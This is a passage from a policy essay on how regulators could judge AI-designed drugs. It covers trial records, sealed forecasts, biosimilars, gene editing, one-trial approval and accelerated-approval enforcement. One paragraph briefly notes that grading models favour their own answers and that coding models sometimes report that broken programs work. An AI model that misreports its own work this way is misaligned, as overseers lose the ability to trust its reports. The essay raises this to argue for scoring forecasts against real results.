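| Rentosertib, lung fibrosis | Target and molecule | Phase 3; results due October 2029 |
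| REC-994, malformed blood vessels in the brain | A new use for a known compound | Dropped in 2025 |
| BEN-2293, eczema | Target | Failed in Phase 2 in 2023 |
| VRG50635, the nerve disease ALS | Target | Failed in an early trial |
| DSP-1181, obsessive-compulsive disorder | Molecule | Dropped by January 2022 |
| SGR-2921, leukaemia | Helped design the molecule | Stopped in 2025 after two deaths |

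Zasocitinib has by far the best evidence. Takeda compared it with a placebo and with apremilast, an older pill, in two pivotal trials of 693 and 1,108 patients (Chovatiya 2026, *Q&A*). After 16 weeks, 69–71% of patients on zasocitinib had clear or almost clear skin, compared with 11–13% on placebo. On the scalp, which is hard to treat, the figures were 74–77% and 7–13%.

A trial with fewer than 20 patients in each group would usually detect a difference that large. Takeda's trials were much bigger because the company also had to compare zasocitinib with an existing drug and look for side effects. The drug went through the ordinary process and didn't need looser standards because of its origin. If AI goes on to produce many drugs with effects this large, proving their benefit will be easier than the rest of their testing.

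Rentosertib, Insilico's drug for lung fibrosis, is the more interesting case for anyone hoping AI will find new ways to treat disease. AI chose its target, and a lead investigator says nobody had linked that target to fibrosis before. In the Phase 2 trial, 71 patients took one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. The average amount of air patients could breathe out rose by 98 millilitres on the highest dose and fell by 20 millilitres on placebo.

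That is a promising result from a very small trial. If the four groups were about equal, each had 18 people, and comparing two groups that size can reliably detect only an effect of at least about 1.1 standard deviations. As with Makena, an unusually unlucky placebo group could account for much of the difference. Phase 3 began in September 2026 and will compare rentosertib with placebo for a year in about 320 patients at 47 Chinese centres. With 160 patients in each group, it could reliably detect an effect a third as large. The investigator expects approval three to four years after the trial's start if everything goes well.

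GB-0895 resembles zasocitinib more than rentosertib, because it is an antibody that blocks TSLP, a protein that an approved asthma drug already blocks. Its maker, Generate Biomedicines, used AI to make the antibody bind more tightly and last longer, so that patients would need an injection only every six months. Two Phase 3 trials will enrol 786 people each.

Most of the failures fit Santoro's explanation. BenevolentAI's BEN-2293 missed its effectiveness goals in April 2023, according to IntuitionLabs. In *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, Bilodeau (2026) lists Verge Genomics' VRG50635 among the field's high-profile setbacks. Recursion gave up REC-994, its lead drug at the time, after early signs of a benefit didn't last. AI had matched that compound to a disease but hadn't chosen a target or designed a molecule, so counting it as a failure of an AI-designed drug is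 as debatable as counting zasocitinib as a success.

The other two failures show that AI can also design a flawed molecule. DSP-1181 was the first AI-designed molecule to enter human trials, in January 2020, and its developers dropped it within two years. Schrödinger stopped work on SGR-2921 after treatment killed two patients. The company's physics-based software also contributed to zasocitinib, so if zasocitinib counts as a success for AI, SGR-2921 should count as a failure.

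AI chose the target for three of the drugs in the table. Two of them failed, and the third has one small positive trial. Three drugs are too few to establish a success rate, but these results don't suggest that AI has solved the problem of choosing targets.

### An old record of newer systems

Defenders of a high prior can fairly object that this evidence is out of date. Owl Posting's *Drugs currently in clinical trials will likely not be impacted by AI* says a drug usually spends four to seven years in laboratory work and then about ten and a half years in trials, during which the company can change the dose or the choice of patients but not the molecule. A drug with Phase 3 results today was therefore designed with methods that are several years old. Chemists identified zasocitinib, for example, before today's general-purpose AI models existed. In Tech Brew's *Anthropic's new biology tools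 aim to expedite the R&D process* (November 2025), Anthropic's head of biology, Eric Kauderer-Abrams, said it was "too early to call it" on AI-designed drugs.

Current systems are clearly better at designing molecules. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes a test in which the company's AI model, Claude, designed proteins from scratch to bind to 15 targets and succeeded with 14. Between 22% and 35% of its individual designs worked, compared with a typical 10–15%. This work used to take a specialist weeks or months for each target.

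*Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude*, published by Anthropic in October 2026, covers work with six drug developers and some of Anthropic's own projects. *Anthropic全面杀入AI制药*, an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, goes through the results. With Divergence Labs, Claude produced about 35,000 antibody designs for a food allergy treatment in a month, almost without supervision. In early screening, 20 designs for one half of the drug could strip the allergy antibody IgE off immune cells, and three did it better than the standard drug. With BigHat Biosciences, Claude helped test about 1,010 variants of several molecules in ten weeks. The best version bound more than ten times as tightly as before, and another candidate clumped less than a hundredth as fast.

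Claude has also done some of the paperwork that delays drugs. At Enveda, it checked 1,061 pages of manufacturing documents and found all 11 problems that human reviewers had found, plus seven they had missed. The time reviewers spent fell from more than 25 hours to under three. Claude also drafted one regulatory document in four hours, a task that normally takes people about three months.

These are large improvements, and some will get drugs to patients sooner under any standard of proof. But they concern molecules and documents, where AI was already strong. Anthropic's own most advanced drug, for a rare childhood form of muscular dystrophy, has shown encouraging early results in mice and could enter human trials in late 2028 at the earliest. Two of the partnerships come closer to the harder problem. Pleiades, a new company set up by the investment firm The Column Group, has used Claude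 to assess 45 target-disease pairings, and Bristol Myers Squibb uses it to predict whether trials will succeed. The article gives no figures on how accurate those judgements have been.

The record therefore probably understates how well current systems design molecules, and nobody knows whether it understates how well they choose targets. Even better tools might not raise the success rate, because companies might use them, as Amodei hopes, on diseases that nobody has managed to treat, where drugs are more likely to fail.

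Trials take years and AI improves every few months, so any drug with Phase 3 results will have come from an outdated system. If that were enough to dismiss a poor record, no result could ever count against an AI designer. A regulator can accept that old failures are weak evidence about new systems and still ask for better evidence about those systems.

### A designer's own confidence

One possible prior is the AI system's own estimate of whether the drug will work. If a model has processed everything published about a disease and estimates a 90% chance that a drug will work, ignoring that estimate seems wasteful.

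The estimate is less informative if the model often gives equally high estimates for drugs that fail. Suppose that 30% of drugs at some stage of development work, and that a model rates 80% of those that work and 40% of those that don't as "very likely to succeed". Out of 100 drugs, 24 that work and 28 that don't would get this rating, so a drug with the rating would have a 46% chance of success, up from 30%. If the model gave the rating to every drug it designed, the chance would stay at 30%, however confident the wording.

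AI models may overrate their own work. Models that grade written answers tend to favour their own, and coding models sometimes report that a program works when it doesn't. A programmer can catch that mistake the same day by running the program, but nobody can check a forecast about a drug until patients have taken it, which may be years later.

Even an honest model will tend to overestimate how well its own designs will work, because it picks the highest-scoring of many candidates, and the top score is usually inflated by error. It could therefore forecast other companies' trials accurately and still be overconfident about the drugs it designed.

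### Sealed predictions

A designer can earn trust in its estimates by making them before the results exist. The company would register each drug with the regulator when it enters human trials, along with the AI system's version and what that system contributed. Before the first patient is treated, the company would submit a sealed forecast, such as "65% that this drug beats placebo on the main measure in Phase 2". The regulator would open and score the forecast when the trial ends.

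A forecaster is well calibrated if things it calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Calibration alone isn't enough, because a model could achieve it by giving every drug the industry's average success rate. The Brier score is a common measure that also rewards telling good drugs from bad. It is the average squared gap between the forecast and the result, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0, so lower is better. In Chancellor's data 28% of drugs pass Phase 2, so a model that said 28% every time would score 0.20. One that said 90% every time would score 0.59. One that correctly sorted the drugs into a better half with a 46% chance and a worse half with a 10% chance would score 0.17. If a designer's forecasts can't score below 0.20, they give the regulator no more information about its drugs than the industry average does.

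The register has to include every drug, especially the abandoned ones. Suppose a company tests ten drugs in Phase 2 and four succeed. If it describes three of the failures as commercial decisions and leaves them out, its reported success rate rises from 40% to 57%. Companies do drop some drugs for commercial reasons, so the fairest rule is to count a dropped drug as a failure unless the company gave its reason before anyone had seen the trial's results.

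A company that uses AI only to improve drugs for proven targets can be expected to beat the industry average even without AI, so its results should be compared with those of other new drugs for proven targets, in the same diseases and years. A regulator should likewise keep separate scores for drugs whose targets AI chose and drugs for which it only designed the molecule. Otherwise, a run of successes with drugs like zasocitinib could lend credibility to a drug like rentosertib.

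### How many results would settle it

Suppose an ordinary drug of some kind has a 40% chance of passing Phase 2, and a company claims a higher rate for its AI-designed drugs. The table shows how many completed trials it would take to detect the improvement 90% of the time, with only a one-in-40 chance of wrongly crediting a company that was no better than average.

| True success rate | Completed trials needed |
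|---|---|
| 50% | About 260 |
| 60% | About 65 |
| 80% | About 15 |
| 90% | About 10 |

The ten trials behind the 2024 count were too few to reliably distinguish a 60% success rate from a 40% one. A designer with a 60% success rate would still have four or fewer successes in ten trials about one time in six. If researchers didn't already know the 40% figure and had to measure it in a comparison group at the same time, they would need about 130 trials in each group.

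A regulator could also keep a running tally of a designer's successes and failures to judge whether its success rate is 60% or 40%. Each success would multiply the odds in favour of 60% by 1.5, and each failure would divide them by 1.5. If the odds started even, they would reach about 26 to 1 once successes outnumbered failures by eight. A designer with a true rate of 60% would need about 40 trials on average to reach that lead.

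The bottom of the table shows that if the strongest predictions are right and AI-designed drugs come to work nine times out of ten, about ten honestly reported trials will be enough to show it. Phase 2 trials rarely take more than two years. Smaller improvements seem more likely in the near term, but they take far longer to detect. IntuitionLabs cites a 2026 count of 117 AI-enabled drugs that had entered human trials, 60 of which had finished Phase 1. Within a few years, there could be enough Phase 2 results to test a success rate of 60%, but that would require pooling results from 63 companies and several generations of AI.

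Forecasts of other companies' trials would provide evidence sooner. An AI system could submit sealed predictions for hundreds of trials already running, and the regulator could score many of them within a year or two. Good scores would show that the current system, and not just its predecessor, understands which targets matter. For the reason given above, they would not show how well it judges its own designs, so the regulator would still need some trial results for those.

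Justifying lighter pivotal trials would require a track record in Phase 3 itself. In Chancellor's data, 55% of drugs pass that phase. Showing that AI-designed drugs had reached a 75% pass rate would take about 60 Phase 3 results, and showing that they had reached 90% would take about 17. Of the eight drugs in the table of candidates, only zasocitinib has finished Phase 3.

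## What can stand in for part of a trial

A company without a long record of successes can still ask a regulator to drop part of a trial if other evidence already establishes what that part would show. The FDA accepts or is considering several such substitutes, whose track records range from many years of results to almost none.

### Copies of approved biological drugs

A biosimilar is only a near copy of a biological drug, because manufacturers make these drugs in living cells and another company's cells never make exactly the same protein. Regulators used to expect a trial showing that the copy worked as well as the original. In October 2025, the FDA's draft guidance *Scientific Considerations in Demonstrating Biosimilarity to a Reference Product* proposed to stop asking for these trials routinely.

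The company would first compare the two proteins in the laboratory, including their structure and how strongly they bind to the target. It would then give both to people, compare the levels in their blood, and check whether the immune system attacks the copy. Latham & Watkins' *FDA Moves to Streamline Approach to Biosimilars* (2025) sets out when these comparisons can be enough. Instruments must be able to characterise both products well, scientists must broadly understand which features make the original work, and the blood-level study must be feasible and relevant. A drug that acts locally, such as one injected into the eye, may still need a trial because its level in the blood is a poor guide to its effect where it acts.

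Laboratory comparisons are often more sensitive than trials. As an invented example, suppose a copy of a drug binds to its target 10% more weakly than the original, which lowers the share of patients who respond from 60% to 59%. A good binding test would detect the weaker binding in an afternoon, while a trial would need about 50,000 patients in each group to reliably detect the lower response rate.

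*Scientific Justification and Policy Recommendations to the US Food and Drug Administration*, which argues for waiving efficacy trials, reports that a review of 95 European applications from 2006 to 2022 found 87 copies that matched the original in the laboratory and in blood levels. All 87 then passed their efficacy trials. That result is still compatible with a failure rate of about 3%, and the review could have missed copies that companies dropped after a failed trial, because it covered only those they submitted. Even so, few substitutes for a trial have such a long record of agreeing with trial results.

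The FDA estimates that skipping an efficacy trial saves one to three years and an average of $24 million, according to Goodwin's *New FDA Guidance Aims to Simplify the Biosimilar Approval Process* (2025). The European Medicines Agency adopted a similar policy in March 2026 in its *Reflection paper on a tailored clinical approach in biosimilar development* (2026).

*Analytical similarity as the primary determinant of monoclonal antibody development* acknowledges that some regulatory scientists and companies still regard the trials as a safety net, especially for products with little history on the market. But an efficacy trial is poor protection against the main remaining danger, a rare immune reaction. Around 2000, after the maker of the anaemia drug Eprex changed its formula, well over 100 patients developed antibodies that stopped them making red blood cells. The reaction was so rare that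 a trial of several hundred people would probably have missed it.

An AI-designed drug rarely qualifies for this shortcut, because a new molecule has no original to match. Even GB-0895, the asthma antibody, was designed to differ from the approved drug with the same target. Laboratory tests can confirm those differences but can't show whether they make patients better or worse off.

### A gene editor for one baby

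KJ Muldoon, born in August 2024, had CPS1 deficiency, a liver disease in which ammonia from digested protein builds up and damages the brain. A team led by Rebecca Ahrens-Nicklas and Kiran Musunuru in Philadelphia took six months to build a gene editor for one of KJ's mutations and test it in animals. The editor changes a single letter of DNA, and a short strand of RNA called a guide leads it to the right place. KJ received the first of three infusions in February 2025.

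A randomized trial of that editor would have been impossible, because it works only in people with KJ's mutation and there may be no one else who has it. In February 2026 the FDA published a draft "plausible mechanism" framework for such treatments. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Advances a “Plausible Mechanism” Framework for Rare Disease Drug Development* (2026) explains that the agency presents the framework as a way to meet the existing legal standard, not as a new standard. The table compares KJ's case with each of the framework's five conditions.

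| Condition | KJ's case |
|---|---|
| A specific abnormality clearly causes the disease | Both copies of the CPS1 gene were faulty |
| The treatment acts on that abnormality or close to it | The editor corrected one of the two mutations |
| Doctors know how the disease develops without treatment | About half of babies with the severe form die in early infancy |
| Tests confirm that the treatment reached or edited its target | No direct check, because a liver biopsy was too risky |
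| The patient's health or the course of the disease improves | KJ could eat more protein and needed half as much medicine |

The framework replaces the comparison group with knowledge of what usually happens to untreated patients. This works if the disease follows a predictable course and the treatment changes that course a great deal. The FDA would expect companies to show that neither other treatments nor natural variation could reasonably explain the improvement. KJ's case is encouraging on that point, but KJ was also growing, eating a special diet and taking medicine, so one baby's progress can't give a precise estimate of the benefit.

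The main uncertainties left are how long the benefit lasts and whether the gene editor also changes DNA in the wrong places. Doctors can't reverse such a change, and a resulting cancer might take years to appear. The FDA therefore expects to require more safety data after approval, and data on the benefit if it might fade.

A company would still struggle if every mutation needed its own application. Another FDA draft, *Individualized Human Genome Editing Products* (October 2026), would let one application cover several versions of an editor. *FDA Proposes a Path for Personalized Gene Editing*, a summary by the trade association MichBio, describes how. The company defines in advance which parts may vary, such as the guide. It can then add versions within those limits using laboratory tests and existing patient data, without a new trial for each. It must still check every combination of guide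 and editor for unwanted edits. The company needs the FDA's approval before widening the limits, and a fundamental change may require a new application.

This is a reasonable use of a prior, because most of the product stays the same and scientists know what the changed part is meant to do. It also suits AI design, since an AI system could propose guides for hundreds of mutations. But the prior has to come from patient data, and if the first ten versions all worked, the true failure rate among similar versions could still be about one in four. MichBio also points out that the draft doesn't show that laboratory results predict how patients will do.

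Holly Fernandez Lynch and Steven Joffe of the University of Pennsylvania support the plausible mechanism framework for treatments suited to only one or a few patients. Their comment to the FDA, *Refining FDA’s Plausible Mechanism Framework* (Penn LDI, 2026), is mainly about how far the framework's use might spread. The draft guidance would require companies to explain why a randomized trial isn't feasible and to document that the mutation is unique to the patient. Yet FDA leaders had written that the approach would be "also available for common diseases", and Tracy Beth Høeg, as head of the agency's drug centre, said it would not be limited to ultra-rare ones. Fernandez Lynch and Joffe also objected that the FDA had broken its own rules for issuing guidance by first announcing the policy in a medical journal.

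Their worry about common diseases is well founded. Alzheimer's, for example, has no single agreed cause in most patients and progresses at very different speeds. Patients on lecanemab still got worse, and researchers could identify a benefit only because a placebo group got worse faster. Without that group, the drug would have looked like a failure, or its apparent effect would have depended on how fast its maker expected untreated patients to decline.

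### One trial instead of two

The default of one trial plus supporting evidence, which Prasad and Makary announced in February 2026, affects far more drugs. They argued that the two-trial rule dates from a time when scientists understood less biology. Its main purpose, they said, was to guard against luck, since a useless drug "must be lucky twice". They also argued that repeating a badly designed trial adds nothing, because a weak comparison treatment or a dubious endpoint would mislead both times. They estimated that each pivotal trial costs $30 million to $150 million (Al-Faruque, 2026, *Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*).

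Most new drugs already had only one pivotal trial, so the practical change is smaller than it sounds. But many of those drugs were for cancer or rare diseases, and the new default extends to common conditions. An analyst quoted by BioPharma Dive said it could help companies in fields such as psychiatry and cardiology. According to Arnold & Porter, FDA reviewers will now have to justify asking for a second trial, whereas companies used to have to justify offering only one.

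Robert Califf, a former FDA commissioner, found the factors that Prasad and Makary listed reasonable, but said that a short article couldn't settle all the details. He noted that many of the heart trials he had worked on were large enough to meet the statistical standard of two trials on their own. A useless drug will pass two ordinary trials about once in 1,600 attempts, and a drug that works will pass both 81% of the time if each trial has 90% power. A single trial with the same one-in-1,600 threshold would match both figures with 20% fewer patients in total. The FDA could therefore ask for one larger trial with a stricter threshold without losing any protection against chance findings.

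A single larger trial with a stricter threshold would lose the protection that a second trial gives against errors other than chance. Makena's first trial would easily have passed the stricter threshold, since a useless drug would do that well less than one time in 10,000. But a second trial, in different women and mostly different countries, found no benefit. Repeating a trial elsewhere checks whether the result depended on something peculiar to the first one, which a larger first trial can't do.

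Other objections concern how the policy was made. Peter Pitts, a former FDA associate commissioner, asked whether anyone besides Prasad and Makary had been consulted, and whether regulators abroad would follow. Richard Pazdur, who led the FDA's cancer centre for many years, told *The Wall Street Journal* that the change and how the agency announced it were among his reasons for leaving. These complaints bear on how consistently reviewers will apply the policy, but they don't show that one trial is too few.

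For AI-designed drugs, the quality of the supporting evidence matters most. If an AI system chose the target after reading the literature, and the company then cites the same literature to confirm that the mechanism is plausible, the company is counting the same evidence twice. Data showing that patients' bodies responded as predicted, or a successful trial of a related drug, would add new evidence.

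### How firm the new policies are

Makary resigned on 12 May 2026, and Prasad and most of Makary's senior deputies have also left. Turow (2026), in *FDA Leadership Upheaval*, warned in June that the FDA might go back to two trials. Makary had announced many policies through articles, podcasts and press releases. A successor can easily reverse policies that never went through the formal process, and courts are less likely to uphold them.

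So far the main policies have survived. In June, after Makary left, the agency put the one-trial default into a draft guidance. The October draft on gene editing, issued under the acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, builds on the agency's earlier moves towards personalised treatment (Jensen, 2026, *FDA unveils guidance for 'plug and play' gene therapies*). But draft guidance doesn't bind the FDA. Since 1997 the law has allowed the agency to accept one trial but not required it to, so a new commissioner could restore the old default without asking Congress. Turow advises companies to get the agency's agreement to their plans in a formal meeting.

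Nobody knows who that commissioner will be. The White House dropped its nominee, Heidi Overton, in mid-November (Lindsey, 2026, *White House drops Heidi Overton's FDA nomination*). She had lost support in the Senate over vaccines, abortion drugs and flavoured vapes, not over standards of proof for new medicines. Analysts expect a Democratic-controlled Congress to decide on the next nominee, but they don't expect the delay to disrupt the agency (Gardner, 2026, *White House pulls nomination for FDA nominee Overton*).

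### Simulating drug levels, side effects and doses

Amodei's proposal to accept AI simulation would cover much more of the process, from animal tests to comparison groups. Researchers have already tested models for several of these steps. Most of the best-tested models are equations that describe the body and use little or no machine learning, but an AI model would have to pass the same kinds of test.

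The strongest results are for predicting drug levels. A model can estimate how a drug spreads through the organs and how quickly the liver breaks it down, and so predict how much exposure to the drug will increase if a patient also takes a second drug that slows the breakdown. In 2015 FDA reviewers compared predictions from 15 company-submitted models against the results of 26 studies in people. The predicted increase was within about 25% of the real one in 21 cases, and within a factor of two in all 26.

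The FDA already accepts such models in place of some studies of drug interactions. The models can spare volunteers unnecessary experiments and help doctors avoid overdoses. But the 2015 comparison mostly involved one well-understood family of liver enzymes, so it is weaker evidence about drugs that leave the body in other ways. Knowing how much of a drug reaches the blood also doesn't show whether the drug helps.

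Toxicity is harder to predict because a drug can cause harm in so many ways. In one of the best tests, published in 2017, Elisa Passini and colleagues simulated the effects of 62 drugs on virtual human heart cells to predict which would cause dangerous heart rhythms. They classified 89% of the drugs correctly, compared with about 75% in earlier experiments on rabbit hearts. That is a good reason to prefer the simulation to rabbit experiments for predicting this risk.

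Trials should still monitor patients' hearts even when the model predicts that a drug is safe. Suppose one candidate in 20 is dangerous, and the model correctly classifies 89% of dangerous drugs and 89% of safe ones. About one in 150 of the drugs it cleared would then be dangerous, a large improvement on one in 20, but 70% of its warnings would be false. The model also simulated healthy cells, while flecainide did its worst damage in patients recovering from heart attacks. And a model of heart rhythm can't detect liver damage or any other harm that its designers left out.

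Models work well for choosing a dose that falls between doses patients have already taken. In 2018 the FDA approved a larger monthly dose of the cancer drug nivolumab, instead of a smaller one every two weeks, based largely on modelling. Earlier trials had shown how patients responded across a wide range of blood levels of the drug, so the modelling required little extrapolation. A later randomized trial in 363 lung cancer patients found little difference between the two schedules.

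A trial of the blood thinner warfarin shows how a dosing model can fail. Too little warfarin allows clots, too much causes bleeding, and the right dose varies greatly between people. Researchers randomly assigned 1,015 patients to a dosing formula that used their genes or to one that didn't. Over the first four weeks, both groups spent about 45% of the time in the safe range. Black patients spent 35% of the time in that range with the genetic formula, compared with 44% with the other, probably because the genetic formula relied on gene variants that matter mostly in people of European descent. Researchers found this problem only in the trial, because the formula had looked accurate in the data its designers used.

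No patients have taken a new AI-designed drug before, so there are no patient results to interpolate between. A model can suggest a sensible range of doses, which could shorten Phase 2, but the company will still have to test them.

### Comparison groups built from past patients

AI can reduce the size of a comparison group without replacing it. A model trained on past patients predicts how each person in a new trial would do without the drug, and researchers adjust for that prediction when they compare the groups. If the predictions have a correlation of r with the outcomes, the number of patients needed for the same statistical power falls by a fraction r². A correlation of 0.5 would cut the number by 25%, and one of 0.7 would cut it by about half.

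The European Medicines Agency accepted a method of this kind from the company Unlearn in 2022. The trial still assigns patients to the drug at random. If the model predicts badly, the company loses most of the saving, but the error affects both groups equally and doesn't make a useless drug look good. Regulators can therefore accept this substitute with little risk, whoever designed the drug.

Replacing the comparison group altogether is much riskier, because any difference between past and present patients can look like an effect of the drug. The best large test comes from Shirley Wang and colleagues, who in 2023 tried to reproduce the results of 32 randomized trials using insurance records. They picked patients who would have qualified for each trial and compared those who had taken one treatment with those who had taken the other. The correlation between their estimates and the trials'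 results was 0.82 overall. It was 0.93 for the 16 trials whose designs the records let them copy closely, and 0.53 for the other 16.

The result for the first 16 is impressive, but the researchers were comparing treatments that doctors were already prescribing, and they knew the trials they had to copy. A company testing a new drug would compare its volunteers with patients from earlier years, who may have had different scans, different doctors and worse care. The regulator also wouldn't have a trial to check the comparison against, so it couldn't tell whether the comparison was as reliable as the first 16 or as unreliable as the other half.

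Comparisons with past patients badly misled doctors in the 1990s, when thousands of women with breast cancer received very high doses of chemotherapy followed by a transplant of their own blood-forming cells. These women lived much longer than past patients had on ordinary doses. But doctors had picked younger and fitter women whose cancer had already responded to treatment, and extra tests had ruled out those whose cancer had spread furthest. In a later randomized trial of women whose cancer had spread, 32% of the transplant group were alive after three years, compared with 38% of those on ordinary chemotherapy.

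AI models can adjust for more patient characteristics than doctors could in the 1990s, but only if those characteristics were recorded. Past patients are therefore a fair substitute for a control group when a treatment's effect is far larger than unrecorded differences between patients could explain, as with CAR-T therapy. They are a poor substitute when a drug is expected to add two months of life, because unrecorded differences could explain an effect that small.

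### Letting AI measure the result

AI could also supply new surrogate endpoints, though the most advanced example measures an existing one more consistently. In MASH, a disease in which fat inflames and scars the liver, the FDA accepts certain improvements in a liver biopsy as a surrogate endpoint when granting accelerated approval. But pathologists often disagree about the same sample. In December 2025 the agency qualified an AI tool, AIM-NASH, to help them score biopsies in trials.

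In a validation study published in 2024, pathologists using the tool scored inflammation and swollen liver cells more accurately than those working without it, as judged by a panel of experts. They did no better on scarring, the feature most closely tied to death from liver disease. A more consistent score lets a company run a smaller trial, because less of the variation between patients is measurement error. But consistency doesn't make the score better at predicting whether a drug prevents liver failure. Researchers would need the same comparison across trials to show that as they would for any other surrogate.

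### Testing a model for one job

In draft guidance from January 2025 on judging AI models, the FDA recognises that a model can be reliable for one purpose and useless for another, so a company must first state the question it wants to answer and exactly what the model will contribute. In the FDA's example, a drug occasionally causes a life-threatening reaction, and the company wants to use a model to identify the trial participants at low risk. They could then go home after their dose while the others stay in hospital for monitoring.

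The company then rates the risk of relying on the model, which depends on how much the model influences the decision and how bad a wrong decision would be. Here both are high, because the model's output alone determines who goes home, and someone sent home by mistake could die. If every participant wore a monitor and got an hourly call from a nurse, the model would have less influence, and weaker evidence could be enough to justify using it.

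Next the company plans how to test the model, preferably agreeing on the plan with the FDA. It then runs the test on data it didn't use for training and reports the results, including any departures from the plan. The last step is to decide whether the model is good enough for that job. If it isn't, the company can collect more data, add other evidence so that less depends on the model, change the model, or give it up.

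This applies the rule that Epstein and Niazi proposed, because the test is whether the model resolves a particular uncertainty. The draft doesn't cover the use of AI to discover drugs, so a company can't use it to get credit for having designed a drug with AI. But regulators could apply the same reasoning to a claim that an AI-designed drug is 90% likely to work. If such a forecast replaced a pivotal trial, it would have the greatest possible influence on a decision with very serious consequences. The only adequate test would be to score the system's past forecasts against the results of real trials.

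### The early-phase AI pilot

On 29 April 2026 the FDA asked for public comments on a proposed pilot programme for AI in early trials. The notice, FDA's *AI-Enabled Optimization of Early-Phase Clinical Trials Pilot Program* (2026), lists possible uses such as finding participants, raising doses safely, spotting side effects and deciding sooner whether to move from Phase 1 to Phase 2. The FDA would recruit companies running or planning early trials and apply the ideas in its 2025 draft on AI models. The notice creates no new route to approval, and the FDA says it would keep its existing scientific and regulatory standards.

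Most of the notice consists of questions, because the FDA had not decided how to choose participants, how long the pilot should last or what to compare it with. The agency asks how often decisions made with AI agree with those made in the usual way, and how to detect a model whose accuracy declines over time. It also asks how to measure whether better early decisions lead to fewer failures in late trials. That measurement would be the most valuable result for anyone estimating a prior.

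Almost 240 organisations and individuals replied by July, according to RAPS. The biotechnology trade group BIO couldn't tell whether the pilot's main aim was to promote AI or to get trial data to the FDA in real time. PhRMA asked that any AI the FDA used in the pilot face the same credibility checks as companies' models, with a person reviewing the output before it influenced a decision. That request became harder to meet when the FDA's first and only chief AI officer left.

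The Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy doubted that the planned three to six months would be long enough to learn much. It certainly wouldn't be long enough to learn about late-stage failures, because a drug that entered Phase 1 during the pilot would normally need several more years to finish Phase 3. The FDA would have to keep following these drugs long after the pilot ended.

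## Making sure the later proof arrives

Early release is defensible only if the promised proof arrives and the drugs that fail leave the market. The United States, the European Union and Japan all require that proof by law. An American early approval continues until somebody ends it, while a European one expires after a year unless the authorities renew it, and a Japanese one expires on a fixed date.

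### Why American trials stalled

In 2022, the health department's inspector general reported in *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* that the FDA's drug centre had approved 278 applications early by the end of 2021, and that 104 of them still had unfinished confirmatory trials. For 35 of the 104, at least one trial had passed its original due date. Four of those had trials that were between five and nearly 12 years late. Medicare and Medicaid spent more than $18 billion from 2018 to 2021 on the 18 drugs with overdue trials. Some of those drugs may work, so the money wasn't necessarily wasted, but nobody could tell which ones did without the trial results.

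The figure of 35 out of 104 understates how often companies were late, because many of the other trials weren't due yet. HCPLive describes a study of 100 trials that companies had finished, or should have finished, by September 2021. Of these, 54 were late, and companies had completed half of the late ones by then, typically a year after the deadline.

One cause of delay is that patients can get the drug without joining the trial. According to *Project Confirm*, the FDA's public record of early cancer approvals, people may not want to risk a placebo once a treatment is on sale. This is one reason companies often run the trial in patients at an earlier stage of the disease. Delay also leads to more delay, because the longer a trial takes, the more likely it is that the standard treatment or the drug's owner will change. BioPharma Dive lists both changes among the main reasons for late trials.

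Companies may also gain little from finishing a trial. Suppose a drug earns $400 million a year in profit and has an even chance of passing its trial. The company keeps that profit if the drug passes and loses it if the drug fails, so each year of delay is worth an average of $200 million. Good results persuade doctors and insurers and can open a larger market, which gives companies some reason to hurry, but that reason can disappear. The FDA approved ProAmatine, a drug for people whose blood pressure drops when they stand up, in 1996 and tried to withdraw it in 2010. Generic copies were still on sale in 2022 without full evidence. According to Managed Healthcare Executive (2022), the inspector general's staff suspected that competition from those copies had weakened the original company's incentive to finish its trials.

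Finally, withdrawal was slow if a company resisted. Most companies agree to remove a failed drug, but the maker of Makena fought removal for two and a half years and could keep selling the drug during that time. Gaffney (2024) points out in *Accelerated Removal* that being able to sell during the dispute gives companies a reason to fight even when they expect to lose.

### The powers Congress added in 2022

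In December 2022 Congress let the FDA require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants accelerated approval. The agency can also set enrolment targets and deadlines, and companies must report their progress about every 180 days. The FDA can withdraw approval under a new procedure if the company doesn't pursue its trial diligently, the trial fails, other evidence shows the drug is unsafe or ineffective, or the company promotes the drug misleadingly. The USC Schaeffer Center (2025) notes that the FDA has also set up an internal council to coordinate early approvals.

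Under the FDA's draft guidance *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway* (2025), a confirmatory trial counts as under way if it has started enrolling, has a realistic completion date and is progressing well enough to meet it. If having the drug on sale would make it especially hard to recruit or keep participants, the FDA may require full enrolment before approval. It may make exceptions for some rare diseases, and for trials that can't start until an outbreak occurs.

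The FDA first refused an early approval on these grounds in March 2024. The drug was odronextamab, an antibody for two kinds of lymphoma. Its maker, Regeneron, said that enrolment in the confirmatory trials was the only obstacle, according to BioCentury's *First complete response letter for lack of confirmatory trial enrollment*. Regeneron later reached the FDA's enrolment target for one of the lymphomas and applied again, with a decision due in July 2025 (Regeneron, 2025). The requirement delayed the decision by about 16 months. If the drug works, that delay harmed patients, but the company did recruit the participants, which many earlier companies had failed to do for years.

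The new withdrawal procedure has had one clear test. The FDA gave Pepaxto, a drug for multiple myeloma, accelerated approval in February 2021 after a single-arm trial. A randomized trial then found that patients on the drug died sooner. The agency proposed withdrawal in July 2023 and completed it 232 days later, compared with 914 days for Makena. *FDA Flexes its New FDORA Muscles in Withdrawing an Accelerated Approval* (Tobolowsky and Butler, 2024) reports that Pepaxto's was the third accelerated approval the FDA itself had ever withdrawn.

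The comparison overstates the new law's effect. Gaffney notes that Pepaxto's maker had already stopped selling the drug, that few people objected, and that the FDA was no longer dealing with the pandemic. The comparison also starts counting after the trial results were available. Counting from when those results first came out or reached the FDA, withdrawing Pepaxto took two years and nine months, and withdrawing Makena took just over four years. Congress set no deadlines for the steps between the results and withdrawal.

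The FDA also still decides whether a failed trial should end an approval. It calls early approvals that remain after a failed trial "dangling", and says it may keep one in place while another trial runs if patients lack alternatives and the failure can be explained. This is sometimes right, because a badly designed trial can miss a real benefit. But a company can nearly always suggest an explanation. IntuitionLabs' *Accelerated Approval Confirmatory Trial Status 2026* (2026) gives the example of the lung cancer drug Lumakras, which received early approval from the FDA in 2021. The agency later refused it regular approval, but left it on sale and gave the company until February 2028 to finish a new trial.

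### Europe's yearly renewal

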